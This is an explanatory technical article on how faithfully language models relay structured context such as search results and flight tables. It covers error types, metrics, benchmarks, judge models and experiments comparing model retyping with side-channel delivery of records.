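# Faithfulness of language model outputs to provided structured context

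## What does it mean for an output to be faithful to structured context?

A large language model writes text by continuing the text in its input. Much of that input now comes from other software, such as web search results, database rows, or a booking system's reply. Input made up of records like these, with named fields, is *structured context*. An output is *faithful* to structured context when it agrees with the records, whether or not the records are true.

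An invented example shows how an output can be unfaithful to its context. Someone asks an assistant about heat pumps, and the assistant runs a search that returns five results. Each result is a *record* with three *fields*: a title, a date and a relevance score between 0 and 1. The score is the search engine's rating of how well the result matches the query.

| Result | Title | Date | Relevance score |
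|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Heat pumps in cold climates: a field trial | 2024-03-11 | 0.92 |
| 2 | Installer survey, northern counties | 2023-10-02 | 0.88 |
| 3 | [title unavailable] | 2025-01-19 | 0.84 |
| 4 | Noise limits for outdoor units | 2022-06-30 | 0.77 |
| 5 | Garden heating on a budget | 2021-04-08 | 0.31 |

The title of result 3 is a *placeholder*, a value that stands in for missing content. Result 5 is a *low-confidence item* because its score marks it as doubtful. The user asks for all five results with every field, and the model lists only four. It gives results 1, 2 and 4 in full, omits result 3, and gives the title and date of result 5 without its score. The input supports every statement in the list, but a user who sees only the list cannot tell that another result exists or that the search engine rated the last one far below the rest.

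### From records to text

Records often reach a model through *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG). Ahead of time, software splits a collection of documents into chunks, turns each chunk into a vector (a list of numbers that represents its meaning) and stores the vectors. When a query arrives, a retriever finds the chunks that match it best and inserts them into the prompt. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) notes that the language model plays no part in retrieval in this common form. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, list other points at which evidence can enter a model, including its weights, but the prompt is the default. They also cover agentic systems, in which the model chooses at run time whether to search, what to search for and when to stop.

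The other common route is a tool call. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes a loop in which the model emits a structured request with a tool's name and arguments, ordinary software runs the operation, and the result goes back into the conversation as further input. Under the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, a server can return its result as JSON, a plain-text notation for named fields, and should also send the same JSON as a block of text. However, an undated survey of 22 popular servers, *Structured Content vs Content*, found that eight sent JSON only as text and ten turned the records into prose, Markdown or similar formats. A field can therefore be lost before the result reaches the model, so a fair test compares the output with the input the model received, not with the underlying database.

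By either route, software cuts the records into *tokens*, which are words or frequent fragments of words. The model then writes its answer one token at a time. If c is the context and y₁, y₂, …, y_T are the tokens of the answer, the probability of the whole answer is a product of one term per token:

p(y₁, …, y_T | c) = p(y₁ | c) × p(y₂ | y₁, c) × … × p(y_T | y₁, …, y_T₋₁, c)

*Looking beyond the next token* (2025) describes a procedure in which the system, at each step, either takes the most probable token or samples one, adds it to the text and repeats. This procedure has no step for inserting a whole record. To report a score of 0.31, the model has to generate those characters again. Record 3 appears in the list only if, after finishing record 2, the system picks the tokens that begin record 3 rather than those that begin record 4.

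The probabilities come from training. In *pretraining*, the model predicts the next token over a very large body of text, which Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, treat as the source of its knowledge of both language and the world. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the training loss compares each prediction with the actual next token. *Instruction tuning* then trains the model on instructions paired with responses that follow them. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare alternative answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to write answers that this reward model scores highly. Aalto University's *Summary* of its course on the subject adds that preferred answers are not necessarily correct. Determining whether that gap makes models worse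 at copying requires separate evidence.

### Omission, alteration and fabrication

An *omission* leaves out something that the task required from the input. An *alteration* changes a value from the input. A *fabrication* adds a record or value that the input does not contain. The four-item list has two omissions, one of a whole record and one of a single field. If the model had given result 5 a score of 0.81, that would be an alteration. If it had written "Heat pump maintenance guide" in place of "[title unavailable]", that would be a fabrication, since the input had no title to alter. The invented title would look more helpful than the placeholder, but it could send the user looking for a document that does not exist.

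Researchers classify unfaithful output in slightly different ways. *Context-Fidelity Boosting* (2026) defines unfaithful content as content that contradicts, ignores or fabricates information relative to the input, which is close to the division above. *HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) sorts hallucinations (output that looks credible but is wrong or unfaithful) into eleven types, including contradiction of the input, baseless information and information omission. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) uses an older division that is still widely used. An *intrinsic* hallucination contradicts the source, and an *extrinsic* one is a statement that the source neither supports nor contradicts. Both terms describe words that are present in the output, so counting only these two types would not catch the record missing from the four-item list.

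Omissions are also harder to notice. Anyone can spot a suspicious number in the output and check it, but readers notice a gap only if they have the input or already know what to expect. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), a study of question answering over scholarly papers, experts coded omissions separately from incorrect statements, and gave an answer both codes when both applied. Some major omissions left an answer that seemed plausible but was useless in practice. When asked about the main limitations of a modelling approach, the system covered computational efficiency and complexity but missed the paper's central point, an exponential growth in combinations that caused all the other limitations. *LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch* (2025) makes the same distinction in automatic checking, with one prompt for missing facts and another for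 added ones.

### Relaying, selecting and summarising

Leaving something out is an error only if the task required including it. In a *relaying* task, the model should pass on every record. If the user had asked which two results to read first, the task would have been *selecting*, and a good answer would have left out result 5 and two of the others. A summary may also be better for leaving out nearly all of its source.

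Under Xu and colleagues' definitions, an omission counts against faithfulness only when the task calls for a complete and accurate representation of the context. They class paraphrasing and data-to-text generation (writing prose from records) as *information alignment*, where the output should not add, omit or alter anything. They class summarisation and question answering over supplied text as *information condensation*. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) includes a prompt with an explicit instruction to relay the input, which is a set of facts in the form subject, predicate, object. The model must express all of the facts in fluent English, add or infer nothing, and preserve "all numbers, dates, and values exactly as given".

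When a task requires every record, omissions can be found by comparing two lists, but they are harder to identify in summaries. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) studies summaries of patient records drafted by language models, and reports that evaluations now find omissions to be the most common failure. It defines an omission as the absence of clinically important information, so detecting one required a model of what clinicians consider important. This model was derived from summaries that clinicians wrote before language models were widely used. An omission rate from that setting depends on a judgement of importance, so it does not apply to a task that requires every record.

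Much of the software used with retrieval is designed to leave things out. Tang and colleagues describe rerankers that choose how many passages to keep for a query, and filters that cut a passage down to the sentences that help with the answer. This is sensible for question answering, since models make poor use of long and noisy inputs, but leaving things out would be a fault in a model that should list everything. It isn't always clear which task a real request calls for. For example, a user who asks "what did you find?" could want the full list or the best two items. Evaluators therefore need to specify the task before they count omissions.

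### Faithfulness and factuality

*Factuality* is agreement with the world. Suppose the installer survey in the example appeared in October 2022, but the search engine gives the year as 2023. A model that lists the survey under 2023 is faithful but not factual. If it writes 2022 without comment, the date is correct, but the model is no longer faithful to its context and the user loses the chance to notice the error in the search index. The model can serve both aims by copying the date and noting that it looks wrong.

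Ji and colleagues use the two words in this way, but they point out that other researchers take the source text as "the fact", which makes factuality and faithfulness synonyms. Readers therefore need to check which comparison researchers made when they claim "factual consistency". Ji and colleagues also observe that an extrinsic hallucination can be true, and even useful as background, although most researchers treat it with caution because it can't be verified from the source. Xu and colleagues broaden faithfulness to include following the instruction and staying consistent within the output. For relaying, the narrower sense is the useful one, in which an output is faithful if its records match the records in the input.

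### Two senses of low confidence

The 0.31 in the example is part of the input. A retriever computed it before the model wrote anything, typically from shared words or the similarity of two vectors. It measures how well a document matches a query, not whether the document is true, and the model only has to report it as given, as it would the date.

A model also has its own uncertainty, which shows in how widely it spreads probability over possible next tokens, or in how much its answers vary when the question changes slightly. Tang and colleagues describe systems that use this uncertainty to decide when to retrieve. FLARE generates an answer sentence by sentence and runs a new search when the model's confidence in the next sentence is low. Rowen rephrases a query, translates it, or sends it to other models, and retrieves when the answers disagree. Asking a model whether it already knows the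 answer takes less computation, but models are poor at judging the limits of their own knowledge.

A model's certainty about what to write next can differ from the score given in a record. A model may copy "0.31" with near certainty, and it may be quite unsure how to continue after "[title unavailable]" even though that record has a fairly high score of 0.84. So a finding about how models behave when they are uncertain doesn't establish how they treat records marked as weak in the input.

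### Data-to-text generation before chat models

Researchers met these problems in data-to-text generation well before chat assistants existed. *Survey of the State of the Art in Natural Language Generation* (2017) distinguishes this field by its non-linguistic input, such as numerical data or a structured knowledge base. In *A Systematic Review of Data-to-Text NLG*, Osuji, Castro Ferreira and Davis (2024) describe the early systems as chains of hand-written modules that first selected the content, then ordered it, divided it into sentences and chose the words. Many of these systems relied on templates with slots, into which the software pasted values directly. This gave them what the review calls "built-in faithfulness", but their prose was stiff and every new subject required new templates.

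Neural systems learned from pairs of data and human-written text instead. Their writing was more natural, but they also began to omit, repeat and invent information. In early 2022, Ji and colleagues devoted a section of their survey to hallucination in data-to-text generation. One of their examples is a basketball report that gives the Houston Rockets' record as 18-4 when the table shows 18 wins and 5 losses. Another is a sentence about a winning streak that appears nowhere in the table. Ji and colleagues attribute part of the problem to training pairs in which the human-written text already departs from the data.

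In *Findings of the E2E NLG Challenge*, Dušek, Novikova and Rieser (2018) collected 62 systems from 17 institutions, all built to turn a few attributes of a restaurant into a sentence or two. As they note, generation for dialogue involves no content selection, so the systems only had to relay the attributes they were given. But the crowd workers who wrote the training texts, though told to mention every attribute, faced no penalty for skipping one. In a sample of 50 texts, 11 left something out and 9 added something, according to the longer account of the challenge, *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019).

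Missing information was the most common error among the systems too. Exceptions included a small set of handcrafted templates, for which an automatic check found no missing or added facts, although its patterns probably suited such repetitive sentences. Sheff2, a plain neural system that had no way to check its output against the data, was at the other extreme. Given a coffee shop called Clowns, near All Bar One, with a customer rating of 3 out of 5, it wrote "Clowns is a pub near All Bar One," which is fluent but changes the coffee shop to a pub and omits the rating. Crowd workers found missing facts in more than 60% of Sheff2's outputs, and the automatic check found them in more than 90%. Sheff2 still came first of 21 systems for naturalness, on which judges ranked sentences without seeing the restaurant data. The judges of overall quality saw the data and placed it in the bottom two. These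 systems learned from one dataset in one narrow domain, so their error rates don't indicate how often a current model would make such errors.

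## How is the gap between input and output measured?

Measuring faithfulness requires comparing the output with the input, so judges who see only the output, like those who ranked Sheff2 first for naturalness, cannot measure it. Software can make the comparison directly when both are structured, but when the output is prose, a person or a model first has to decide which facts it expresses.

### Counting records and fields

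Suppose that a task requires n records from the input, and that the model's output contains m records. The evaluator pairs each output record with the input record it represents and finds k pairs. Then:

item recall = k / n

item precision = k / m

Item recall falls when the model omits a record, and item precision falls when it invents or repeats one. Neither depends on whether the fields are right. If the required records hold F field values in total, and the output gives c of them correctly and in the right record, then:

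field fidelity = c / F

*Exact match* is stricter. It is 1 if the output contains every required record and value with nothing added or changed, and 0 otherwise. *Groundedness* starts from the output instead. If the output makes s statements and the input supports g of them, then:

groundedness = g / s

In the heat pump example, the user asked for five results with three fields each, so n is 5 and F is 15. The model listed four results, all from the input, so item recall is 4/5 and item precision is 4/4. It gave all nine values for results 1, 2 and 4, and two of the three values for result 5, so field fidelity is 11/15. If each value counts as one statement, the input supports all 11 statements and groundedness is 1.0. Exact match is 0, and the list would also score 0 under a rule that gives no credit when the number of records is wrong.

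The next table compares this list with three other answers the model could have given.

| Output | Item recall | Item precision | Field fidelity | Groundedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results 1, 2 and 4 in full, result 5 without its score | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| The same list, with 0.81 as the score of result 5 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| Result 1 alone, in full | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
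| All five results in full, with an invented title for result 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

The single result gets a perfect groundedness score, higher than the list that has 14 of the 15 values right. Groundedness doesn't penalize omissions because an omitted record adds nothing to g or s. If every statement in an answer has support, the score stays at 1.0 as long as at least one statement remains. If some statements lack support, deleting one of those raises the score. A model could therefore improve its groundedness by leaving out records it was likely to get wrong.

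Field fidelity has a different weakness, because it treats omitted and altered values alike. It is 0.73 whether the model leaves out the score of result 5 or changes it to 0.81, although a wrong score could mislead the user more than a missing one. To tell these errors apart, evaluators need to count omissions and alterations separately. They can also calculate field fidelity over only the records that appear, which gives 11/12 for the original list because the missing score still counts as an error but the missing record does not.

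The results also depend on how the evaluator pairs output records with input records. The last row of the table assumes that the evaluator recognises result 3 by its date and score. An evaluator who paired records by title would find one record missing and one fabricated, and both item recall and item precision would drop to 4/5. Unique identifiers in the input avoid this problem if the model copies them correctly. Evaluators must also decide whether "11 March 2024" matches "2024-03-11", and whether a null value is the same as a missing field.

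The exact-match rate drops quickly as records get longer. If a model copies each value correctly with probability 0.98, and errors are independent, it gets all 15 values right only 74% of the time (0.98¹⁵ ≈ 0.74). A model can therefore have high field fidelity but a low exact-match rate, so the rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many values each answer contains.

### Valid format and correct content

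Developers often ask a model for JSON and supply a *schema*, which specifies the answer's fields and their types. Software can easily check whether an answer fits the schema, but a wrong date in a date field will pass. In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) measured how much this check misses. They gave 21 models a text, a question and a schema, and asked for JSON with values drawn from the text. The texts were 5,000 sets of Wikipedia passages, 209 documents that software had converted from page images, and 115 meeting transcripts.

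Their main measure, *value accuracy*, is a form of field fidelity. It is the share of values in the reference answer that the model gives exactly, in the same position. GLM-4.7 had the highest value accuracy on the Wikipedia passages, at 83.0%. Its JSON fitted the schema 97.2% of the time, but only 52.6% of its answers matched the reference completely. GPT-5.4's JSON fitted the schema 99.97% of the time, and 48.6% of its answers matched completely. (The percentages are weighted towards complex schemas.) In one meeting transcript, the target market for a product was people aged "15 to 35 years", but a model returned "25 to 35". That answer has the right format and looks plausible, so only a comparison with the transcript would reveal the error.

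The benchmark also has a more lenient measure, which gives partial credit for words shared with the reference answer. Singh and colleagues call it "faithfulness", but it is narrower than agreement with the input. The answer "25 to 35" has three words, the reference has four, and they share two, so the wrong age range gets 2 × 2 / (3 + 4), or 57% of full credit. Partial credit suits descriptions, where a paraphrase can be correct, but not numbers, dates and identifiers.

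Exact matching, by contrast, is too strict. It gives no credit for "United States" where the reference has "American", and it treats every list as ordered, so a single missing record can make every later record count as wrong. In the four-item heat pump list, result 4 is in third place and result 5 in fourth, so only the six values of results 1 and 2 match by position. Value accuracy would be 6/15, although the list has 11 correct values. For text sources, the benchmark also sets a minimum coverage of 0.95, which the list would fail. Singh and colleagues defend the strict order for receipts and timelines, but acknowledge that it over-penalises lists whose order doesn't matter.

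Another of their measures, *path recall*, is the share of expected positions that the answer fills, whether or not the values are right. GLM-4.7 scored 96.7% on the Wikipedia passages. Most of the shortfall came from answers that didn't fit the schema, which the benchmark gives a path recall of zero. Among the answers that did fit, path recall works out at about 99.5%. So when the schema named the fields, the model rarely left one empty, and nearly all of its errors were wrong values. The gap was wider on the longer meeting transcripts, where 90.4% of its answers fit the schema and path recall was 84.4%.

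Many providers can force a model's output to fit a schema. Singh and colleagues tried this with three models on the meeting transcripts, and value accuracy changed by between −0.7 and +3.3 percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained the most, from 23.7% to 27.0%, while the share of its answers that fitted the schema rose from 86.0% to 95.6%. Answers that don't fit the schema score zero, so most of that gain probably came from fewer such answers, not from more accurate values.

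Some of these errors were errors of reading or reasoning, because the models had to find the values in running text and sometimes combine two passages, for example to decide whether two film directors had the same nationality. The error rates therefore don't measure how often models miscopy records. But the benchmark does show that outputs can pass a format check 97% of the time while about one value in six is wrong.

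### Grounding leaderboards

For long prose answers, researchers often measure some form of groundedness. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes a prominent example, FACTS Grounding, which is part of a set of benchmarks from Google. Each test gives the model a document of up to 32,000 tokens and a request, such as to answer a question about the document, summarise it or rewrite it. The model must use only the document. Two judge models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, separately decide whether the response is grounded. A response with even one unsupported claim counts as inaccurate. The score is the percentage of responses judged accurate, averaged over the two judges.

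In the results from December 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 74.2%. Gemini 2.5 Flash (69.9%), GPT-5 (69.6%) and Gemini 3 Pro (69.0%) were too close to rank with confidence. Claude 4.5 Opus scored 62.1%, and o4 mini was last of 15 models with 29.3%. Newer models have since replaced most of these, so the scores are a poor guide to current performance.

The all-or-nothing rule favours short answers, since each extra claim is another chance to fail. To prevent a model from raising its score with brief, evasive answers, Cheng and colleagues also have the judges decide whether each response sufficiently addresses the request. A response that doesn't is counted as inaccurate. In one of their examples, the request is for the main advantages and disadvantages of wind energy, and the rejected response mentions only that wind is renewable and clean and has "some challenges too".

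FACTS Grounding penalises an answer that leaves out nearly everything, but it does not count omissions. Its check gives one yes-or-no verdict on the whole response, and all three published examples of rejected responses are too vague to be useful. A list of four out of five search results is specific and mostly complete, so it could well pass and receive full marks.

Another benchmark in the same set does measure omissions. For questions about images, human annotators listed the essential facts, and a judge model checks whether each response covers them. A separate verdict records whether the response contradicts anything known. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than GPT-5 on coverage (67.7% against 59.9%) but worse on avoiding contradictions (58.8% against 64.7%), so either score alone would have given a misleading comparison of the two models. The coverage check is still loose. When Cheng and colleagues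 tested the judge against human raters, they set the threshold for a pass at half of the essential facts, so a response that included four results out of five would pass.

The grounding judges make many mistakes. Cheng and colleagues compared them with human ratings of 320 responses, about 79% of which were grounded. Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with the human rating 75.9% of the time and GPT-5 71.6%. A judge that always answered "grounded" would have agreed more often than either but found no errors. The researchers chose the judges by a measure that gives equal weight to grounded and ungrounded responses. Given this error rate, an average over many responses is more informative than any single verdict.

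The documents in FACTS Grounding are mostly prose. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) is closer to structured context because it includes data-to-text generation as well as summarisation and question answering. It gives a judge model human-annotated examples of hallucinations, which makes the judge better at finding new ones. But its leaderboard ranks models by hallucination, which doesn't usually include omissions such as a missing table row.

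### Checking facts by entailment

To find omissions in prose, an evaluator has to start from the input and look for each fact in the text. Dušek and Kasner (2020), in *Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference*, automated this before chat assistants were common. They used a classifier for *natural language inference*, which takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis. It estimates the probability that the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. Their method has three steps:

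1. Turn each input fact into a short sentence with a template, such as "The [field] of [subject] is [value]."
2. To find omissions, use the generated text as the premise and each fact in turn as the hypothesis. If entailment isn't the most probable of the three results, the fact counts as omitted.
3. To find hallucinations, use all the facts together as the premise and the generated text as the hypothesis. If entailment isn't the most probable result, the text counts as containing a hallucination.

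Their example has two input facts, that Blue Spice is a pub and that it is by the riverside. The generated text is "You can bring your kids to Blue Spice in the riverside area." The classifier gives a probability of 0.97 that this text entails the riverside fact, but only 0.04 that it entails the pub fact, so the pub counts as an omission. The probability that the two facts entail the text is only 0.11, because neither mentions children, so the method also reports a hallucination. For the heat pump list, the omission check would include the sentence "The relevance score of result 5 is 0.31", which nothing in the list entails.

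The omission check identifies which fact is missing, but the hallucination check gives only one verdict for the whole text. Using both checks makes sense only when the output should relay every input fact. Dušek and Kasner note that when the output should include only some of the facts, an evaluator must either run only the hallucination check or supply the selected facts.

On restaurant descriptions from the E2E challenge, the method agreed with a handwritten checking script on 91% of outputs when it had to name the type of error. On WebNLG, a more varied dataset, it agreed with human ratings of correctness over 75% of the time. Dušek and Kasner examined 100 disagreements from each dataset and judged their own method to be right in 45 of the E2E cases and 42 of the WebNLG cases, so its true accuracy is probably higher. One common disagreement arose when a system described a price of "less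 than £20" as "cheap". The method marked this as an error, which is too strict for a restaurant description but correct for a task that requires exact values.

Judged against expert labels, Dušek and Kasner's classifier was 97.8% accurate on the output of one E2E system but only 60.0% accurate on descriptions written by people, whose wording varied more. Current models also vary their wording more than the E2E systems did, so the lower figure may be the better guide to how the classifier would do on their prose. Dušek and Kasner left long texts for later work. *LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch* still uses their approach of checking in both directions, but with a newer model and separate prompts for missing and added facts.

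### Why model judges miss omissions

A simpler approach is to give a model the output and ask it to find whatever is wrong. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that models asked to review a list this way catch wrong additions far more often than deletions. They used 240 answer keys, each a set of synonyms for one sense of a word, taken from the lexical database WordNet. They prepared three versions of each key: one intact, one with two wrong words added and one with two correct words deleted. The reviewing model saw a definition, an example sentence and one version of the key, and had to name any words to remove or add. It got credit for a planted error only if it named the added or deleted word.

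| Reviewer | Wrong additions found | Deletions found | Needless additions per intact key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.706 | 0.100 | 1.10 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.860 | 0.148 | 1.18 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.860 | 0.375 | 5.46 |

As with human readers, a wrong addition is in plain view, but a deleted word is one that the reviewer has to come up with itself. The largest model found more of the deleted words, but it also proposed more than five needless words for each key that had nothing missing. (Some of those may have been real synonyms, as WordNet is incomplete.)

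This test is harder than checking relayed records because the reviewer had no source list and had to recall the synonyms. Chen and colleagues ran a closer test with GPT-5.1, giving the reviewer the full source list of 15 words, a rule such as "contains a double letter", and a key that should have contained every listed word that satisfied the rule. Over 114 lists, the reviewer found 94.3% of the wrong additions and 63.6% of the deletions, which seems much better.

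However, GPT-5.1 also proposed removals for 64.0% of the intact keys and additions for 54.4% of them. Chen and colleagues subtract these false-alarm rates from the detection rates. That leaves 0.30 for wrong additions and 0.09 for deletions, and the confidence interval for deletions includes zero. On the synonym keys, the figure for deletions was −0.27, because the model proposed additions to intact keys more often than it recovered deleted words. The subtraction may be too harsh, because any needless word counted as a false alarm, but a detection counted only if it named the right word. Still, a judge that often reports omissions in complete lists is of little use for finding real ones, so tests of a judge should include outputs with no errors.

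Other experiments in the paper help explain the difference. Using the same kind of 15-word lists, Chen and colleagues asked models either to write out every word that satisfied the rule or to answer yes or no for each word separately. They scored both tasks by F1, which combines precision and recall into a score from 0 to 1. Qwen2.5-72B scored 0.77 on the yes-or-no questions and 0.48 when it wrote out the list. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-3B, scored 0.60 and 0.26 respectively. In a follow-up test, 42% of the words that the 3B model wrote were not on the list, compared with 1% for the 14B model, so some of the small model's errors were copying failures.

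The models did far better when they wrote the rule as a short Python program and ordinary software applied it to the list. With this method, Qwen2.5 models from 3B to 14B scored at least 0.98. Extended reasoning before the answer also raised GPT-5.1's score for writing out the list from 0.67 to 0.98. Most of the paper's tests did not use extended reasoning, so a judge that works through the records before answering may miss fewer omissions than these results suggest.

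Chen and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that even a reviewer that could judge any single item perfectly could not certify that a list was complete without knowing what the complete list contained, or at least how many items it should have. Nobody has a definitive list of synonyms, but when the context is structured, the input is the definitive list. An evaluator can therefore check for omissions by asking, for each input record, whether it appears in the output. This is the omission check from Dušek and Kasner's method, and it uses the skill at which models did better in Chen and colleagues' tests, although they did not try it on relayed records. If the output is also structured, software can compare the two lists without a judge. Counting the records would show that one of the five heat pump results is missing.

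## How much do models lose when they pass records on?

The loss depends mostly on how many records there are. Models from 2024 and 2025 usually passed on a handful of records correctly but often lost some when there were dozens. Later models did better, though even the strongest models of early 2026 damaged documents they had to edit repeatedly. The most direct measurements come from two studies of assistants that search for flights.

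### Relaying a list of flights

In *Structured Hallucination in Tool-Using Agents* (2026), Hoang tested relaying almost in isolation. The model, taken from a travel assistant in commercial use, received a list of flights and a fixed instruction to present it. Hoang had saved the list from a real search so that every run used the same data. The model never saw the traveller's question, so it did not have to choose which flights to include.

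The experiment ran 50 queries under each of four conditions, for 200 trials. In three conditions, the model wrote out the flights itself, as a Markdown table, as a block of JSON, or through the provider's feature for output that fits a schema. Mean field fidelity was between 0.87 and 0.89 for all three formats, too close to rank them. The errors included wrong times, shortened names and missing rows, and nothing in the output indicated them.

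The formats did differ on the largest search results. Some lists stopped early without warning, and others broke off because the output exceeded a streaming limit. Only the schema feature worked on these results, at 1.5 times the latency. These differences didn't show in the averages because most lists were shorter.

In the fourth condition, *side-channel delivery*, software sent the flights to the traveller's screen as data, alongside the model's text. Field fidelity was 100% by construction, because no record passed through the model. This method took about a quarter of the time that the Markdown table did.

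### Retyping compared with side-channel delivery

Hoang (2026), in *Fidelity Collapses with Table Size, Not Turn Count*, compared two versions of an assistant run by AwardWise, a company Hoang is affiliated with. In one test conversation, the user asks for flights from Frankfurt to Bangkok bookable with loyalty points, then says "At least 2 seats please" and then "Only afternoon departures". Each follow-up has one correct answer, the complete set of flights that meet the conditions so far, so the assistant has to filter the flights exactly and then pass on every record that qualifies.

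In the retyping version, which Hoang calls SYNTHESIS, the search results go into the model's context. After each follow-up, the model works out which flights qualify and writes the table as JSON. In the side-channel version, called BYPASS, the results go into the assistant's stored data, and the model sees only the search terms and the number of flights. The model turns a follow-up such as "Only afternoon departures" into a filter setting, and ordinary software applies the filter to the stored records and sends the matching rows to the screen. AwardWise uses this version with its customers. The retyping version follows a sample travel assistant from Google that the company had used as the basis for its own. None of the six agent frameworks whose documentation Hoang checked in July 2026 used side-channel delivery by default.

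Both versions used Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the same settings and closely matched prompts. Hoang saved 408 real search results, containing 9,809 records from 36 routes, and replayed results from this collection to both versions. Three runs of each of 24 scripted conversations gave 339 scored answers per version.

Software found the correct answer to each follow-up by applying the intended filter to the saved data. An answer with the wrong number of flights scored zero. Otherwise, its score was the share of field values that matched, out of up to 15 per flight, and it counted as fully correct only if every value matched. The retyping version got 45.7% of answers fully correct and the side-channel version got 92.3%, a gap of 46.6 percentage points (confidence interval 35.7 to 57.1).

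The workshop study's rule about the number of flights affects how to read its average field fidelity of 0.87 to 0.89. A few shortened lists, each with a score of zero, could account for much of the loss, so the average doesn't necessarily mean that about one value in eight was wrong in a typical answer.

The side-channel version failed in a different way, with the model choosing the wrong filter settings in 22 of its 26 failed answers. In those cases, the traveller saw real flights that matched a slightly different request. A wrong setting can hide flights or show too many, but it can't change a price or a departure time.

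In the side-channel version, software filters the records as well as storing them, so the 46.6-point gap probably includes filtering errors as well as copying errors. In Chen and colleagues' tests with lists of 15 words, models were much worse at writing out every word that satisfied a rule than at writing a short program to apply the rule. Hoang did not test the intermediate design, in which software filters the records and the model retypes the result. The workshop study found losses without any filtering, so retyping must account for some of the gap, but neither study shows how much.

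### How the loss grows with the number of records

To isolate the effect of size, Hoang took one large search result from each of six routes and gave the assistant only the first 5, 10, 25, 50 or 100 rows. The request was always for afternoon departures. Three runs per route produced 18 answers at each size.

| Rows in the search result | Retyping: fully correct | Side channel: fully correct |
|---|---|---|
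| 5 | 83% | 100% |
| 10 | 72% | 100% |
| 25 | 44% | 100% |
| 50 | 39% | 100% |
| 100 | 6% | 100% |

The heat pump search, with five results, would be at the easy end of this range. The model still failed on about one answer in six at that size, though each flight has more fields than a heat pump result.

Like exact match, the rate of fully correct answers falls with length even if the model handles each record equally well. If every row had the same independent 3.6% chance of spoiling the answer, 83% at five rows would become 40% at 25 rows and 3% at 100, which is close to what Hoang measured. But the published counts for the Frankfurt to Bangkok route suggest that the model also lost a larger share of the flights in longer tables. In two failures on medium-sized tables, the model's summary mentioned one more flight than its table contained (12 against 11, and 19 against 18). At 100 rows,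 the correct answer had 42 flights and the three runs listed 20, 30 and 34, so item recall was at most 48%, 71% and 81%.

The length of the conversation mattered much less. Another 20 conversations each included the same 16-row table and a second table whose size varied. With retyping, 77.5% of the answers about the 16-row table were right. Even in conversations where retyping failed completely on a 194-row table, nine out of ten answers about the 16-row table were right. Hoang then placed small, medium and large tables at the start, middle and end of conversations in every combination. When the table came first, accuracy was 92% for small tables, 33% for medium ones and 0% for large ones. Position had no detectable overall effect, although accuracy on small tables fell to 58% when they came last.

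### Differences between models

Hoang repeated the 24 conversations with three more models. A separate test gave all four models varying numbers of rows from the start of one 198-row search result, with six runs at each size, to find the size at which retyping began to fail.

| Model | Retyping: fully correct | Side channel: fully correct | Size at which retyping broke down |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 17.4% | 67.0% | under 10 rows |
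| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 27.1% | 82.9% | 10 to 25 rows |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.7% | 92.3% | 50 to 100 rows |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.0% | 92.6% | gradual decline to 50% at 198 rows |

More capable models stayed accurate on longer tables, but all of them eventually made errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro got every answer right up to 25 rows, then 83% at 50 rows and 67% at 100. Across all conversations, using Pro roughly halved the gap between retyping and side-channel delivery, but each answer cost five times as much as retyping with Flash.

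These thresholds are rough because they depend on the data as well as the model. Flash seemed reliable up to somewhere between 50 and 100 rows on this one search result, but over six routes it had already fallen to 44% at 25 rows. GPT-4o-mini failed all six runs at five rows but got two of six right at ten.

The models also failed in different ways. GPT-4o-mini often produced broken JSON, left out required fields, or gave a duration as "21h 55m" where the schema required a whole number. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to return valid JSON with no table in it. In 29 runs, its summary gave the correct number of flights, as in "Found 48 award flights", but the flights were missing. The Gemini models usually returned a tidy table of real flights, but it was the wrong set.

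In this experiment, the models that failed least often also produced the failures that were hardest to notice. A program can reject broken JSON, and a traveller can see that a table is missing, but neither has a reason to check a tidy table that leaves out some flights.

### Real flights, wrong set

Hoang audited all 99 failed retyping answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash in the tests of table size. In 96 of them, every row was a real flight with essentially correct fields, but the set of flights was wrong. In one case, the model listed only 55 of the 74 correct flights. By the measures used for the heat pump list, that answer would have item precision and groundedness of 1.0 but item recall of 0.74.

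The next request in that conversation was for afternoon departures. The correct answer had 11 flights, but the model returned 45. It had started from its own shortened list of 55 and then failed to apply the new filter properly. At least 34 of the 45 flights should not have been there, so this time the model's error was mostly including wrong flights rather than leaving out correct ones.

These errors can carry over because each wrong table becomes part of the context for the next answer. The retyping version failed 71.9% of the time after a wrong answer, compared with 31.4% after a correct one. Large tables may explain some of that difference, since they make several answers in the same conversation difficult. Hoang traced the rows and found that at most 30% of the traceable failures were consistent with reusing an earlier wrong table. The side-channel version cannot reuse a wrong table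 because it starts from the stored records each time.

Altered values were rarer. In 25 of 943 answers that contained flights, the model corrupted an identifier, for example by changing the connecting flight BR62 to BR68. Counting the rows would not reveal these errors, which were concentrated in large tables. One run had them in 24 of its 103 rows.

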